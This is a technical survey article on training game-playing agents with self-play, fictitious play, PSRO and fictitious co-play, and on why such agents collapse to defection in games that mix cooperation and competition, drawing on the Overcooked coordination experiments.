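# Fictitious Co-Play and Population-Based Training in Games That Mix Cooperation and Competition

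## What is a coopetitive game, and what counts as a collapse to defection?

Fictitious co-play is a method for training a software agent to play games with partners it has never met. The agent practises with a frozen pool of other agents, including copies saved early in their training, so that it encounters both clumsy and skilled partners. Researchers developed the method for games in which all players share one reward. Related population-based methods come from games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Many dealings between firms, states and people fit neither description, because the parties gain by working together but also compete over the proceeds. An agent that trains in such a setting may stop cooperating altogether, and experiments have produced conflicting results about how far the training population is responsible.

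These methods belong to reinforcement learning, which Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) define in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* as learning to solve sequential decision problems through repeated interaction with an environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions from what it has observed, and its return is the total reward it collects in one episode, or complete play of the game. The agent learns by trying actions and adjusting its policy to increase its expected return. When several agents share the environment, each one's return depends on the policies of the others, and if the others are learning too, the problem changes while the agent is trying to solve it.

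### Three kinds of game

In a common-payoff game, every player receives the same reward. Albrecht and colleagues give a two-player example in which each player picks A or B and both earn 10 if the picks match.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 10 |

In a zero-sum game, the players' rewards add up to zero in every outcome. Rock-paper-scissors is a familiar example. Each cell below gives the row player's reward, then the column player's.

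| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| **Paper** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Scissors** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

A coopetitive game lies between pure cooperation and pure competition. The players gain by creating value together and compete over how to divide it. Researchers more often call it a mixed-motive game. The standard small example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player either cooperates (C) or defects (D).

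| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two cooperators split 6 points equally. If one player defects on a cooperator, the total falls to 5 and the defector takes all of it. Two defectors produce only 2 points in total.

A small change in a game's rewards can change what kind of game it is. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with football. Teammates who care only about winning have a common goal. If each player is paid a bonus per goal, their motives become mixed, because a player may now shoot when a pass would serve the team better. If a corrupt manager offers a much larger sum to the first player to score an own goal, individual and collective interests conflict outright, and the game is a social dilemma.

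The word "coopetition" comes from business. Fisher (1992), in *Preaching Love Thy Competitor*, a newspaper profile of the networking company Novell, reported that its head, Ray Noorda, used "co-opetition" for the firm's philosophy of working with rivals to grow the whole networking industry, and its own share with it. Adam Brandenburger and Barry Nalebuff brought the term into management strategy with a 1996 book. In *The Rules of Co-opetition*, they write that the practice was relatively rare at the time but has since become common among rivals such as Ford and GM. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, a benchmark for training agents in coopetitive games, credit the pair with coining the word, although Noorda used it at least four years before their book. They also repeat the field's maxim, "cooperate to grow the pie, compete to split the pie."

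### Why two sensible players defect

A best response is the policy that earns a player the most against a given partner or mix of partners. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player facing a cooperator earns 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. A player facing a defector earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection is the best response in both cases, which makes it a dominant action. It is therefore also the best response when the player is unsure what the partner will do. If the partner cooperates with probability *p*, cooperation earns 3*p* on average and defection earns 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. Defection earns 1 + *p* more, so its advantage grows as the partner becomes more likely to cooperate.

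A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which every policy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing alone. The single-round prisoner's dilemma has exactly one, in which both players defect and earn 1 each. Moving to mutual cooperation would triple both players' earnings. This would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off. But neither player can bring it about alone, and a player who cooperates while the other defects earns 0 instead of 1.

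Du and colleagues call a two-player game a social dilemma if it meets two conditions. First, mutual cooperation must give each player a higher payoff than mutual defection, cooperating alone, or taking turns exploiting each other. In this game, taking turns averages 2.5 a round, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation. Second, players must have a reason to defect. The reason is greed if defecting on a cooperator beats mutual cooperation (5 against 3), and fear if mutual defection beats cooperating alone (1 against 0). The prisoner's dilemma has both greed and fear.

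In the stag hunt, the only reason to defect is fear that the other player will. Two players who hunt stag together earn 4 each, while a player who hunts stag alone earns nothing. A hare hunter earns 3 if the other player hunts stag and 2 if both hunt hare. Stag is the best response to stag and hare is the best response to hare, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, even in a single round. Stag pays better only if the partner hunts it more than two-thirds of the time. Early in training, agents act roughly at random, and against a partner who picks each option half the time, hare earns 2.5 on average and stag earns 2. Albrecht and colleagues describe the feedback loop that can follow, in which each agent's shift towards hare makes stag a worse choice for the other. Agents can therefore fail to cooperate even when neither would gain by exploiting a cooperator.

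### What repetition adds

When the same two players meet repeatedly, a policy can depend on earlier rounds. Tit-for-tat, the best-known example, starts by cooperating and then copies its partner's last move. It is a conditional cooperator, a policy that cooperates only if its partner does.

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium however long the game lasts, because cooperating in any round against a partner who always defects loses a point and doesn't change the partner's later play. Repetition can add other equilibria. Suppose that after each round the game continues with probability γ, and that both players cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever. Continuing to cooperate earns 3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3/(1 − γ). Defecting now earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good when γ is 1/2 or more, which corresponds to an expected length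 of at least two rounds. Tit-for-tat is more forgiving and requires a higher γ. A player who defects can restore cooperation by accepting one round of retaliation, so cooperation holds only when γ is at least 2/3, or three expected rounds.

The general results are known as "folk theorems". As Albrecht and colleagues summarise them, if players give enough weight to the future, an equilibrium can produce any feasible set of returns that gives each player at least the lowest return the others could force on that player. In the prisoner's dilemma, that lowest return is 1 per round. The theorems therefore allow full cooperation, permanent defection and many outcomes in between, but they don't determine which of these a learning process will reach.

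The argument fails when both players know which round is last. Both defect in that round because there are no later rounds in which to be punished. Cooperating in the round before therefore brings no future benefit, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so in equilibrium the players defect throughout. This result is fragile, though. Against a tit-for-tat partner in a game of 100 rounds, the best response is to cooperate 99 times and then defect once, which earns 302 points, while constant defection earns 104. An agent that cannot observe the round number cannot time that final defection, so for it a long finite game is much like an open-ended one. Memory matters more than knowing the round number, because an agent whose policy ignores its partner's earlier moves cannot reward or punish them. Two such agents are in effect playing the single-round game, however many times they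 repeat it.

### Collapse, and what looks like it

Collapse to defection means that training settles on little or no cooperation and low returns, although a cooperative outcome would give every player a higher return. A temporary dip that later training reverses does not count. Zero-sum games are also excluded, because they have no cooperative outcome that is better for every player. A collapse can occur even if the learner makes no mistake. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, a perfect learner ends at mutual defection, which counts as a collapse because both players would get more if both cooperated. Defecting against a partner who will defect regardless is not a collapse, since the agent has no better reply.

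Low returns alone are poor evidence, because at least three other failures produce them.

Partners may miscoordinate. In the matching game above, a player who has learned always to pick A and a stranger who has learned always to pick B earn nothing, though both are competent and want the same thing. Miscoordination also happens in coopetitive games, even between players who are willing to cooperate. If one of two tit-for-tat players opens with a defection, each keeps copying the other's last move, so they take turns defecting forever and both average 2.5 instead of the 3 they could have had by cooperating.

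Training may also diverge numerically, meaning that the values inside a neural network grow until the computer can no longer represent them, and the record fills with entries that are not numbers. If the software replaces those entries with zeros, or averages only the runs that did not diverge, the published score does not describe any strategy. Pant and Yu track divergence separately, reporting the fraction of results that stayed finite instead of a simple success or failure.

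An agent that never learned the task can easily be mistaken for a defector in games more complex than a two-by-two table. In Clean-up, a test environment that Du and colleagues describe, agents earn reward by picking apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans a polluted river. Skilled free-riders who all leave the cleaning to others end up with no apples, and so do agents that have learned neither to clean nor to pick. Placing one agent among partners who do clean distinguishes the two cases, because only a skilled free-rider will then harvest many apples.

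Telling these failures apart takes several measurements. The cooperation rate is the share of moves that are cooperative, or the average level of cooperation when agents can choose how much to cooperate. In the latter case, the equilibrium level may be above zero, so "little cooperation" has to mean little compared with the jointly best level. Du and colleagues found agreement across the methods they reviewed that the collective return, the sum of all players' returns, is important, but little consensus on how to measure cooperativeness. The sum also hides exploitation. A defector and a cooperator together earn 5 of a possible 6 points, but the defector gets all 5, so individual returns should be reported too.

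A return should be compared with what a random policy earns, what the players earn in equilibrium, and what they earn at the joint optimum, the outcome with the largest total. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, the last two are 1 and 3 per player. Two players who choose at random average 2.25 each, while two defectors earn only 1, so agents that score below random play may still have learned something. It is more informative to compare policies against the same partner. Against a partner who moves at random, a consistent defector averages 3 a round and a random policy averages 2.25, which shows the defector's competence.

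| Failure | Cooperation rate | Return per round in the prisoner's dilemma | Check that identifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse to defection | Near 0 | Near 1, the equilibrium value | Beats a random policy when both face the same random partner |
| Miscoordination | Often intermediate | Below 3, for example 2.5 | Return recovers with a partner who follows the same convention |
| Numerical divergence | Meaningless | Missing or arbitrary | Non-finite values in the training record |
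| Task never learned | Near that of a random policy | Near 2.25 if its partner also plays at random | No better than a random policy against any fixed partner |

The choice of test partner affects all of these figures. An agent that defects against copies of itself may still cooperate with tit-for-tat, but a test that uses only copies could not distinguish it from an agent that defects against everyone. Du and colleagues say that an agent that meets strangers in a mixed-motive game should reciprocate with partners who are willing to cooperate and withstand those who try to exploit it. An unconditional defector does only the second, so testing it only against hostile partners would miss the collapse.

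## How do these methods choose training partners?

An agent learns whatever pays against the partners it meets, so the choice of partner shapes training as much as it shapes testing. Write J(π, ρ) for the return that an agent following policy π can expect when its partner follows policy ρ. If the agent meets partners ρ₁ to ρₖ with probabilities σ₁ to σₖ, training seeks the policy π that maximises

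σ₁J(π, ρ₁) + σ₂J(π, ρ₂) + … + σₖJ(π, ρₖ).

That policy is a best response to the mix of partners. While the partners stay fixed, they are part of the environment, so finding the policy is an ordinary single-agent problem. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that any reinforcement learning algorithm can then be used. Self-play, fictitious co-play and related methods differ mainly in who the partners are, how often each one appears, and whether they keep learning while the policy is being trained.

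### Self-play

In self-play, the agent's partner is a copy of itself. After the two play an episode, the learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy to raise the agent's return, as if the copy's behaviour were fixed. The copy then receives the new policy, so all the weight σ is on the latest version. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more broadly, to include practice against past versions.

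In self-play, an agent trains with a copy of itself, which takes no extra work to produce and is always an even match. This works well in games where a policy that beats the current one also beats its predecessors. Rock-paper-scissors isn't such a game, so an agent that plays rock learns to play paper, then scissors, and then rock again.

Common-payoff games expose a different weakness. In the matching game, both players earn 10 if they pick the same letter. If an agent starts out picking A slightly more often than B, A earns more for both copies, and they soon pick it every time. Another run of the same program may settle on B, and the agents from the two runs will then miscoordinate if paired. In a coopetitive game, each copy learns from its own reward, so sharing a policy does not give the copies a shared interest.

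### Fictitious play

One remedy for cycling is to respond to everything the other player has done so far. George W. Brown proposed such a rule in 1951 as a way of solving games. In each round of fictitious play, a player counts how often the other has chosen each action, treats those frequencies as the probabilities of its next action, and plays a best response to them. If ȳₜ is the other player's average play over the first t rounds, then

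xₜ₊₁ = a best response to ȳₜ, and ȳₜ₊₁ = ȳₜ + (yₜ₊₁ − ȳₜ)/(t + 1).

Each new action moves the average by a smaller step than the one before.

If two players use fictitious play in rock-paper-scissors, both opening with rock and breaking ties in the order rock, paper, scissors, they then play paper three times, scissors five times and rock seven times. Their actions keep cycling in ever longer runs, but the frequencies approach one third each, which is the equilibrium. Julia Robinson proved in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (1951) that the averages converge to a solution in every two-player zero-sum game. Convergence can be slow, though. For rock-paper-scissors, the bound in *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (Cloud, Wang and Kerr, 2023) shrinks with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so a guarantee ten times tighter takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

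The averages also converge in common-payoff games, but the players can still do badly. Suppose that two players of the matching game open with A and B. Each responds to the other's first move, so they play B and A in the second round. Each has now seen one A and one B and is indifferent. If they always break this tie by returning to A and B, they never match. Their average play approaches half A and half B, which is an equilibrium. Players who randomised independently at those rates would earn an average of 5 a round, but these two earn nothing.

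This failure depends on the players moving simultaneously. Berger (2005), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, notes that players in Brown's version update their beliefs in a different order than in the modern one. If the players choose in turn, as Robinson describes the procedure, the second player sees the opening A and matches it at once.

### Neural fictitious self-play

A table of frequencies is enough for a game with three actions, but a poker policy has to cover an enormous number of situations. *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015) therefore replaced both halves of Brown's rule with machine learning. Reinforcement learning finds an approximate best response, and supervised learning, which trains a model to imitate recorded examples, estimates the average policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*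 (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) extended this method to neural networks and named it neural fictitious self-play (NFSP).

Every player is an NFSP agent with two networks, Q and Π. Q estimates the value of each action, and the agent approximates a best response by choosing the highest-valued action, with occasional random exploration. Π is trained to imitate the agent's own past best responses, so it represents the agent's average policy.

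1. At the start of an episode, the agent decides which policy to follow: the best response with probability η, or the average policy with probability 1 − η.
2. It stores every transition (situation, action, reward, next situation) in a memory for Q. If it is following its best response, it also stores its situations and actions in a second memory, for Π.
3. It adjusts Q to reduce the squared error (r + max Q′(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))². Here r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, the maximum is over the next action a′, and Q′ is an older copy of the network that the agent refreshes from time to time.
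4. It adjusts Π to reduce −log Π(s, a), which makes the stored actions more probable.

The two networks need different training data, and the parameter η sets the balance. Q should learn a response to the other agents' average policies, so those agents have to play their averages. But Π learns from examples of best responses, which the agents produce only by playing them. Heinrich and Silver set η to 0.1 in Leduc hold'em, a miniature form of poker, so opponents followed their average policies in nine episodes out of ten. Learning stalled when η was set to 0.5.

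At each position, the average must also weight each past policy by how often that policy reaches it. For example, one policy might reach a certain betting position in 90% of games and raise there, while another reaches it in 10% and folds. A player who picks one of the two at random before each game will raise in 90% of the games that reach the position, not half of them. Recording whole episodes produces this weighting automatically. The memory for Π must also represent all of training, so it holds a random sample of everything the agent has stored there. When Heinrich and Silver kept only a window of recent behaviour, play diverged from equilibrium.

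An approximation that needs less computation does not use Π. The program saves versions of the agent during training and draws one at random as the opponent for each episode, so the 101st version meets each of its 100 predecessors 1% of the time. Zhang and colleagues describe variants that favour some predecessors over others. One samples only from the most recent share of them. Another, prioritised fictitious self-play, weights each opponent by a function of the agent's win rate x against it. Suppose the agent beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. Weights of 1 − x give them about 7%, 33% and 60% of the games, which concentrates practice on the hardest opponent. Weights of x(1 − x) give them about 21%, 58% and 21%, which favours even matches. A coopetitive game has no winner, so a designer would have to replace win rate with another measure, such as the agent's return.

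### Population play

In population play, several agents learn at the same time. The program draws two of them for each episode, and both learn from the result. With N agents, agent i tries to maximise

(1/N) × [J(πᵢ, π₁) + J(πᵢ, π₂) + … + J(πᵢ, πₙ)], where n = N,

while the other policies are changing too. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, used a population of 32 and drew both players at random with replacement, so an agent occasionally met itself.

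When training partners are still learning, they and the agent adapt to each other. In a common-payoff game, this tends to erase the population's variety. If 20 of 32 agents favour A in the matching game, the other 12 earn more by switching to A. Strouse and colleagues therefore describe agents trained by population play in such games as not very different from self-play agents.

Members of a population can learn from different rewards. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg and colleagues (2018) trained agents together on a video-game version of Capture the Flag. Winning was too rare a signal to learn from easily, so each agent also developed its own internal reward.

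The term "population-based training" is looser than "population play". *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses "population-based training" for a family of methods that keep partners frozen while a new agent learns.

### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot and colleagues introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method that builds a pool of policies one at a time. An oracle here is any procedure that returns an exact or approximate best response.

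1. Give each player an initial policy, such as one that acts at random.
2. Play the saved policies against one another and record their average returns in a payoff table.
3. Pass the table to a solver, which assigns a weight σ to each saved policy.
4. For each player, train a new policy as a best response to the other players' saved policies, drawn according to those weights.
5. Add the new policies to the pool, fill in the missing entries of the table, and return to step 3. Stop when new policies no longer earn appreciably more, or when the budget runs out.

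Zhang and colleagues work through rock-paper-scissors with a solver that computes a Nash equilibrium of the table. The pool starts with rock, so the best response is paper. Paper beats rock, so the solver puts all the weight on paper, and the best response is scissors. With all three in the pool, the solver gives each a weight of one third. Nothing beats that mix, so the process can stop. Self-play, which keeps no record of its earlier policies, would have gone back to rock.

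The solver largely determines what kind of method PSRO is. If the solver puts all the weight on the newest policy, PSRO becomes iterated best response, a form of self-play against the previous version. If it weights all policies equally, PSRO reproduces fictitious play. A Nash solver in a two-player game gives the double oracle algorithm, which Lanctot and colleagues built on.

Outside zero-sum games, a table may have several equilibria with different payoffs, so the solver has to select one. The matching game has three: both players pick A, both pick B, or both randomise equally. Lanctot and colleagues warn that responses can overfit to whichever equilibrium the solver returns. Their solvers give every saved policy a minimum probability, so that a new policy gets some practice against all of them. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021) instead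 uses correlated equilibria, in which players act on recommendations drawn together, much as a traffic light coordinates drivers, and no player gains by ignoring its own recommendation. In the matching game, one coin toss could send both players to A or both to B, for a payoff of 10 every time, compared with an average of 5 when they randomise independently.

Regret is a natural measure of progress in PSRO. A player's regret is the most it could gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs, and a set of policies is a Nash equilibrium exactly when every player's regret is zero. According to Bighashdel and colleagues, PSRO with a Nash solver reaches an equilibrium in a finite game given enough rounds, provided that training has some chance of finding a profitable deviation whenever one exists. But regret doesn't measure how high the payoffs are at an equilibrium. Mutual defection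 in the single-round prisoner's dilemma has zero regret, even though both players would do better if they both cooperated.

PSRO usually ends with a weighted mix of policies. At the start of each episode, a player samples one policy according to the weights and follows it to the end. The size of the payoff table limits PSRO in practice, because the table needs an entry for every combination of the players' policies. With 20 policies per player, that is 400 entries for two players and 160,000 for four.

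### Fictitious co-play

Strouse and colleagues designed fictitious co-play (FCP) mainly for play with human partners, with whom it outscored the alternatives they tried. They tested it in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks fill a pot with three tomatoes, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it, and both receive 20 points for each delivery. One kitchen is a ring, where the cooks block each other unless they both go clockwise or both go anticlockwise. A stranger may follow the other convention or be bad at the game, and FCP provides practice with both kinds of partner.

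In stage one, the researchers trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a network's initial values. The runs were independent, so different agents could settle on different conventions. Each run lasted one billion steps, and the program saved a checkpoint every ten million steps, or 100 in all. The researchers then kept three checkpoints from each run:

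- the first, an untrained agent that acts more or less at random;
- the one whose reward came closest to half of the final reward;
- the last, a fully trained agent.

This produced a pool of 96 frozen policies. The earlier checkpoints added a range of skill without extra training, since each run passed through them anyway. Strouse and colleagues chose 32 runs after trying between 4 and 128. Performance with a stand-in for human players rose with the number of runs and levelled off at about 32.

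Stage two trains one new agent. For each episode the program draws a partner from the pool with equal probability, and only the new agent learns from the result. The objective, in the form that Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) use in *POPGEN* for training against frozen populations in general, is to find the policy π that maximises

(1/96) × [J(π, ρ₁) + J(π, ρ₂) + … + J(π, ρ₉₆)].

The agent plays a third of its episodes with an untrained partner and another third with a half-trained one. To get a high average score, it must be able to do most of the work alone and also coordinate well with an expert. Because the partners are frozen, the agent cannot rely on them to adapt to its habits.

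Strouse and colleagues trained both the self-play partners and the final agent with V-MPO, a learning algorithm that makes actions more probable if they turned out better than expected and limits how far one update can move the policy. The network was a ResNet, which processes the image of the kitchen, followed by an LSTM, which carries information from one step to the next.

That memory lets a single policy adapt to different partners. Suppose half of the partners in a pool always pick A in the matching game and half always pick B. Over a ten-round episode, an agent without memory averages 5 a round, or 50 in total. An agent with memory also averages 5 in the first round, but the partner's first move shows which type it is, so the agent earns 10 in each of the other nine rounds, for an average total of 95.

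Training does not always find such an adaptive policy, even when it would earn more reward. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, argue that a best response to a large pool can settle into a fixed compromise that does passably with every partner. They tested this in a 16-round signalling game in which each partner used a private code. As the pool grew, a single best-response agent fell behind a system that chose among several specialised policies by inferring the partner's intentions.

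The word "fictitious" refers to fictitious self-play, in which competitive agents train against past checkpoints to avoid cycling through the same strategies. FCP also uses past checkpoints as partners, but it does not aim to reach an equilibrium. In fictitious play, both players keep responding to each other, and the process can settle only where neither gains by changing strategy. FCP trains a single response to a fixed pool. The finished agent never joins the pool and no partner responds to it, so the process does not drive the two sides towards an equilibrium. FCP amounts to one pass through the training step of PSRO, with equal weights and a pool made in advance by self-play. Its objective also omits J(π, π), the return when two copies of the finished agent play together, so good results with the pool do not guarantee good results between copies.

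In a game that mixes cooperation and competition, the players' rewards differ, so a designer must decide whether the new agent maximises its own return or the pair's total. The designer must also decide this for the partners in stage one.

The checkpoint rule also relies on reward to measure skill. In the single-round prisoner's dilemma, self-play that goes from random choices to mutual defection starts at 2.25 points per player and ends at 1. Half of the final reward is 0.5, lower than any reward in the run. The closest checkpoint would be a late one, so the "half-trained" partner would be another defector.

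### Maximum-entropy populations

Different seeds do not guarantee different strategies. When Teiletche and colleagues trained self-play and FCP pools on a version of *Overcooked* that uses onions, most of the partners specialised in fetching them. Agents trained with those partners seldom had to fetch onions themselves, and hardly ever did so with new partners.

*Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2021) adds a reward for variety while the pool is being built. Let π̄(a | s) be the probability that a randomly chosen member of the pool takes action a in situation s. Each member plays with a copy of itself and learns from R − α log π̄(a | s), where R is the ordinary reward and α sets the size of the bonus. The bonus is largest for actions that the pool seldom takes. The average of −log π̄(a | s) over the pool's actions is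 the entropy of π̄, which measures how widely those actions are spread. In the matching game, the entropy is 0 if every member picks A and about 0.69 if half pick A and half pick B. It is also about 0.69 if every member chooses between A and B by tossing a coin, so high entropy alone does not show that a pool contains distinct conventions.

Zhao and colleagues also rank the final agent's training partners by its current return with them and sample the low-return partners more often. Equal sampling can favour an agent that does very well with easy partners and neglects difficult ones. With three partners and the simplest setting, the hardest partner appears in half of the episodes, the next in a third and the easiest in a sixth. In a coopetitive game, a partner may rank as hard because it defects, in which case the rule would give the agent more practice against defectors.

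### The methods compared

| Method | Who is in the pool | Frozen or still learning | Whose reward trained the partners | What the final agent is optimised for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | The agent's current copy | Learning in step with the agent | The copy's own, from the other seat | Return against itself |
| Fictitious play | The other player's average past play | Still changing | The other player's own | Best response to that average; in some games the averages approach an equilibrium |
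| Neural fictitious self-play | Other agents, mostly following their average policies | Learning | Each partner's own | An average policy close to a Nash equilibrium |
| Population play | All the agents in training | Learning | Each partner's own | Average return across the current population |
| PSRO | Saved policies, weighted by a solver | Frozen in each round, while the pool grows | Each partner's own | Best response to the weighted pool; with a Nash solver, the final mix approaches an equilibrium |
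| FCP | Three checkpoints from each of 32 self-play runs | Frozen | The reward shared by both players, earned with copies of themselves | Average return across the pool |
| Maximum-entropy population | Self-play agents trained to differ | Frozen while the final agent trains | The shared reward plus a bonus for variety | Return across the pool, weighted towards hard partners |

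## Where do these methods work, and why?

### Zero-sum games

Fictitious play has its strongest guarantee in two-player zero-sum games, where an equilibrium policy is useful against any opponent. A player who picks rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each cannot lose on average, whatever the other player does. Exploitability measures how far a pair of policies falls short of this standard. If J is player 1's return, it is

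½ × [max J(π′₁, π₂) − min J(π₁, π′₂)],

where the maximum is over π′₁ and the minimum over π′₂. This is what a perfectly informed opponent would earn on average by playing a best response, taking each seat half the time. Always picking rock has an exploitability of 1, because the opponent can always pick paper. At an equilibrium, exploitability is zero.

The exploitability of average play under fictitious play falls to zero, by Robinson's theorem. If the players have m and n actions, the classical bound shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/(m+n−2)) after t rounds. With ten actions each, making the bound ten times tighter takes 10¹⁸ times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate was t^(−1/2), which would require only 100 times as many.

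Karlin's conjecture is false in general. Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, studied a game in which one player scores if both pick the same one of n options. If ties between equally good actions are always broken in the least helpful way, fictitious play converges at a rate of only t^(−1/n). This left open whether the slow rate depended on ties. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, constructed a ten-action game with no ties after the first step, in which the rate is t^(−1/3). *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) proves that the exponent can be arbitrarily close to zero, even without ties. According to *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026), however, Karlin's rate holds for a family of games that generalises rock-paper-scissors.

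Neural versions of fictitious play have limited training budgets, and within those limits the theorem has not given them an advantage. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, compared NFSP and PSRO with three policy gradient methods trained by ordinary self-play. Policy gradient methods make actions more probable if they turn out better than expected. The five test games were a version of liar's dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. Each game has millions of distinguishable situations, far more than the miniature poker games often used in research, but the team wrote software that computes exploitability exactly in under two minutes.

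One study tested seven algorithms. For each algorithm and game, it tried 50 settings with three random seeds each, then reran the best five with ten new seeds each, for a total of 7,000 runs of ten million steps. The three policy gradient methods did best and were about equal. NFSP matched them in a few cases but usually did worse, and PSRO did badly in most of the games. In direct matches, scored 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the policy gradient method PPO beat NFSP by 0.09 to 0.28 points per match and PSRO by 0.28 to 0.49.

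This result is surprising because simple self-play tends to cycle in such games. All three policy gradient methods limit the size of each update and reward the policy for keeping its choices spread out, which can reduce this cycling. Rudolph and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers set that reward too low and so underrated these methods. PSRO also has to solve a new learning problem in every round, so it completes few rounds in ten million steps. The comparison is limited because four of the five games are similar, the team tested only the original versions of NFSP and PSRO, and preliminary runs suggested that all the algorithms would keep improving with more training. The result doesn't contradict the convergence theorem, which assumes exact best responses and sets no limit on the number of rounds.

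### Why a shared reward helps

In common-payoff games, fictitious play also converges to an equilibrium. However, *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games* (Panageas, Patris and colleagues, 2023) proved that the time it needs can grow exponentially with the number of actions, even with two players. FCP avoids this problem by training a single best response instead of looking for an equilibrium. This is a good approach when the reward is shared.

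Let J₁(π, ρ) be the agent's return when it follows π and its partner follows ρ, and let J₂(π, ρ) be the partner's return. If π* is a best response to ρ, then for every other policy π,

J₁(π*, ρ) ≥ J₁(π, ρ).

In a common-payoff game J₁ and J₂ are the same number, so it is also true that

J₂(π*, ρ) ≥ J₂(π, ρ).

In a fully cooperative game, the agent's return J₁ equals its partner's return J₂, so a best response to the partner also maximizes the partner's return. The same holds for average returns over a pool of partners. In a zero-sum game, J₂ = −J₁, so a best response leaves the other player with as little as possible, which is what a designer wants from a competitor. In a coopetitive game, neither equation holds, and a best response guarantees nothing about the partner's return.

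Even with a shared reward, the argument has three limits. First, it treats the partner's policy as fixed, so the best response may earn less than the players could earn by both changing their policies. For example, if two players earn 10 when both pick A, 8 when both pick B, and nothing otherwise, the best response to a partner who always picks B earns only 8. Second, the argument concerns the average over the pool, so the agent may still do badly with a few of its members. Third, and most important, it covers only partners in the pool. How well the agent does with strangers depends on how closely the pool resembles them, which has to be tested by experiment.

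### The original experiments in *Overcooked*

Strouse and colleagues explicitly limited their study to common-payoff games. They used five kitchens, each of which calls for a different kind of coordination:

- **Cramped:** a small room in which the cooks easily block each other.
- **Asymmetric:** two separate rooms, one better placed for filling the pots and the other for delivering soup.
- **Ring:** a loop that works only if both cooks go round in the same direction.
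- **Circuit:** a longer loop in which a cook can work alone, but passing tomatoes across the counter is faster.
- **Forced:** one cook can reach the tomatoes and dishes and the other can reach the pots and the delivery point, so neither can make soup alone.

The researchers compared FCP with self-play, population play and behavioural cloning play. Behavioural cloning play trains a model to imitate recorded human games, then trains an agent with that model as its partner. The researchers recorded five games between people in each kitchen. They used half of the data to train the partner model and the other half to train a second imitation model, the "human proxy", which they kept for testing.

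The other test partners were 60 self-play agents of varying skill and network design, and a group of untrained agents. FCP scored highest with all three kinds of partner in every kitchen. With the human proxy, it even beat behavioural cloning play, which, unlike FCP, had trained with an imitation of a person.

The researchers then changed the pool to find out what mattered. The table gives the average number of soups delivered per 540-step episode.

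| Test partner | Full FCP pool | Final checkpoints only | Final checkpoints only, varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Removing the earlier checkpoints from the partner pool cut the score with the human proxy by more than half. Varying the size and memory of the partners' networks recovered part of that loss, but it didn't improve the score when the pool already included the checkpoints. In these kitchens, practice with unskilled partners therefore helped more than practice with a wider range of experts.

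In the human study, 114 people recruited online each played 20 one-minute games with a random sequence of agents and kitchens. Teams with an FCP agent delivered significantly more soup than teams with any other agent (p < 0.001 in each comparison). Participants also preferred FCP, but the margin over behavioural cloning play was narrow (p = 0.047), and in the asymmetric and forced kitchens they sometimes preferred other agents. The players' movements suggest why FCP did well. In kitchens with two pots, FCP used both about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. It also spent more time moving in all but one kitchen, which suggests it got stuck behind its partner less often.

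Ordonez (2022), in *Fictional Co-Play for Human-Agent Collaboration*, a bachelor's project at Delft University of Technology, replicated the method on a single consumer graphics card and found a much smaller benefit. The pool contained two checkpoints from each of eight self-play runs of 2.5 million steps, and the final agent trained for 3.75 million steps. Training took about 25 million steps in total, compared with about 33 billion in the original. Ordonez tested the agent only in the cramped kitchen, with three seeds and a human proxy. FCP scored slightly higher than published results for self-play and a population-based method, but lower than an agent trained with a human imitation model. Its scores also varied the most between seeds.

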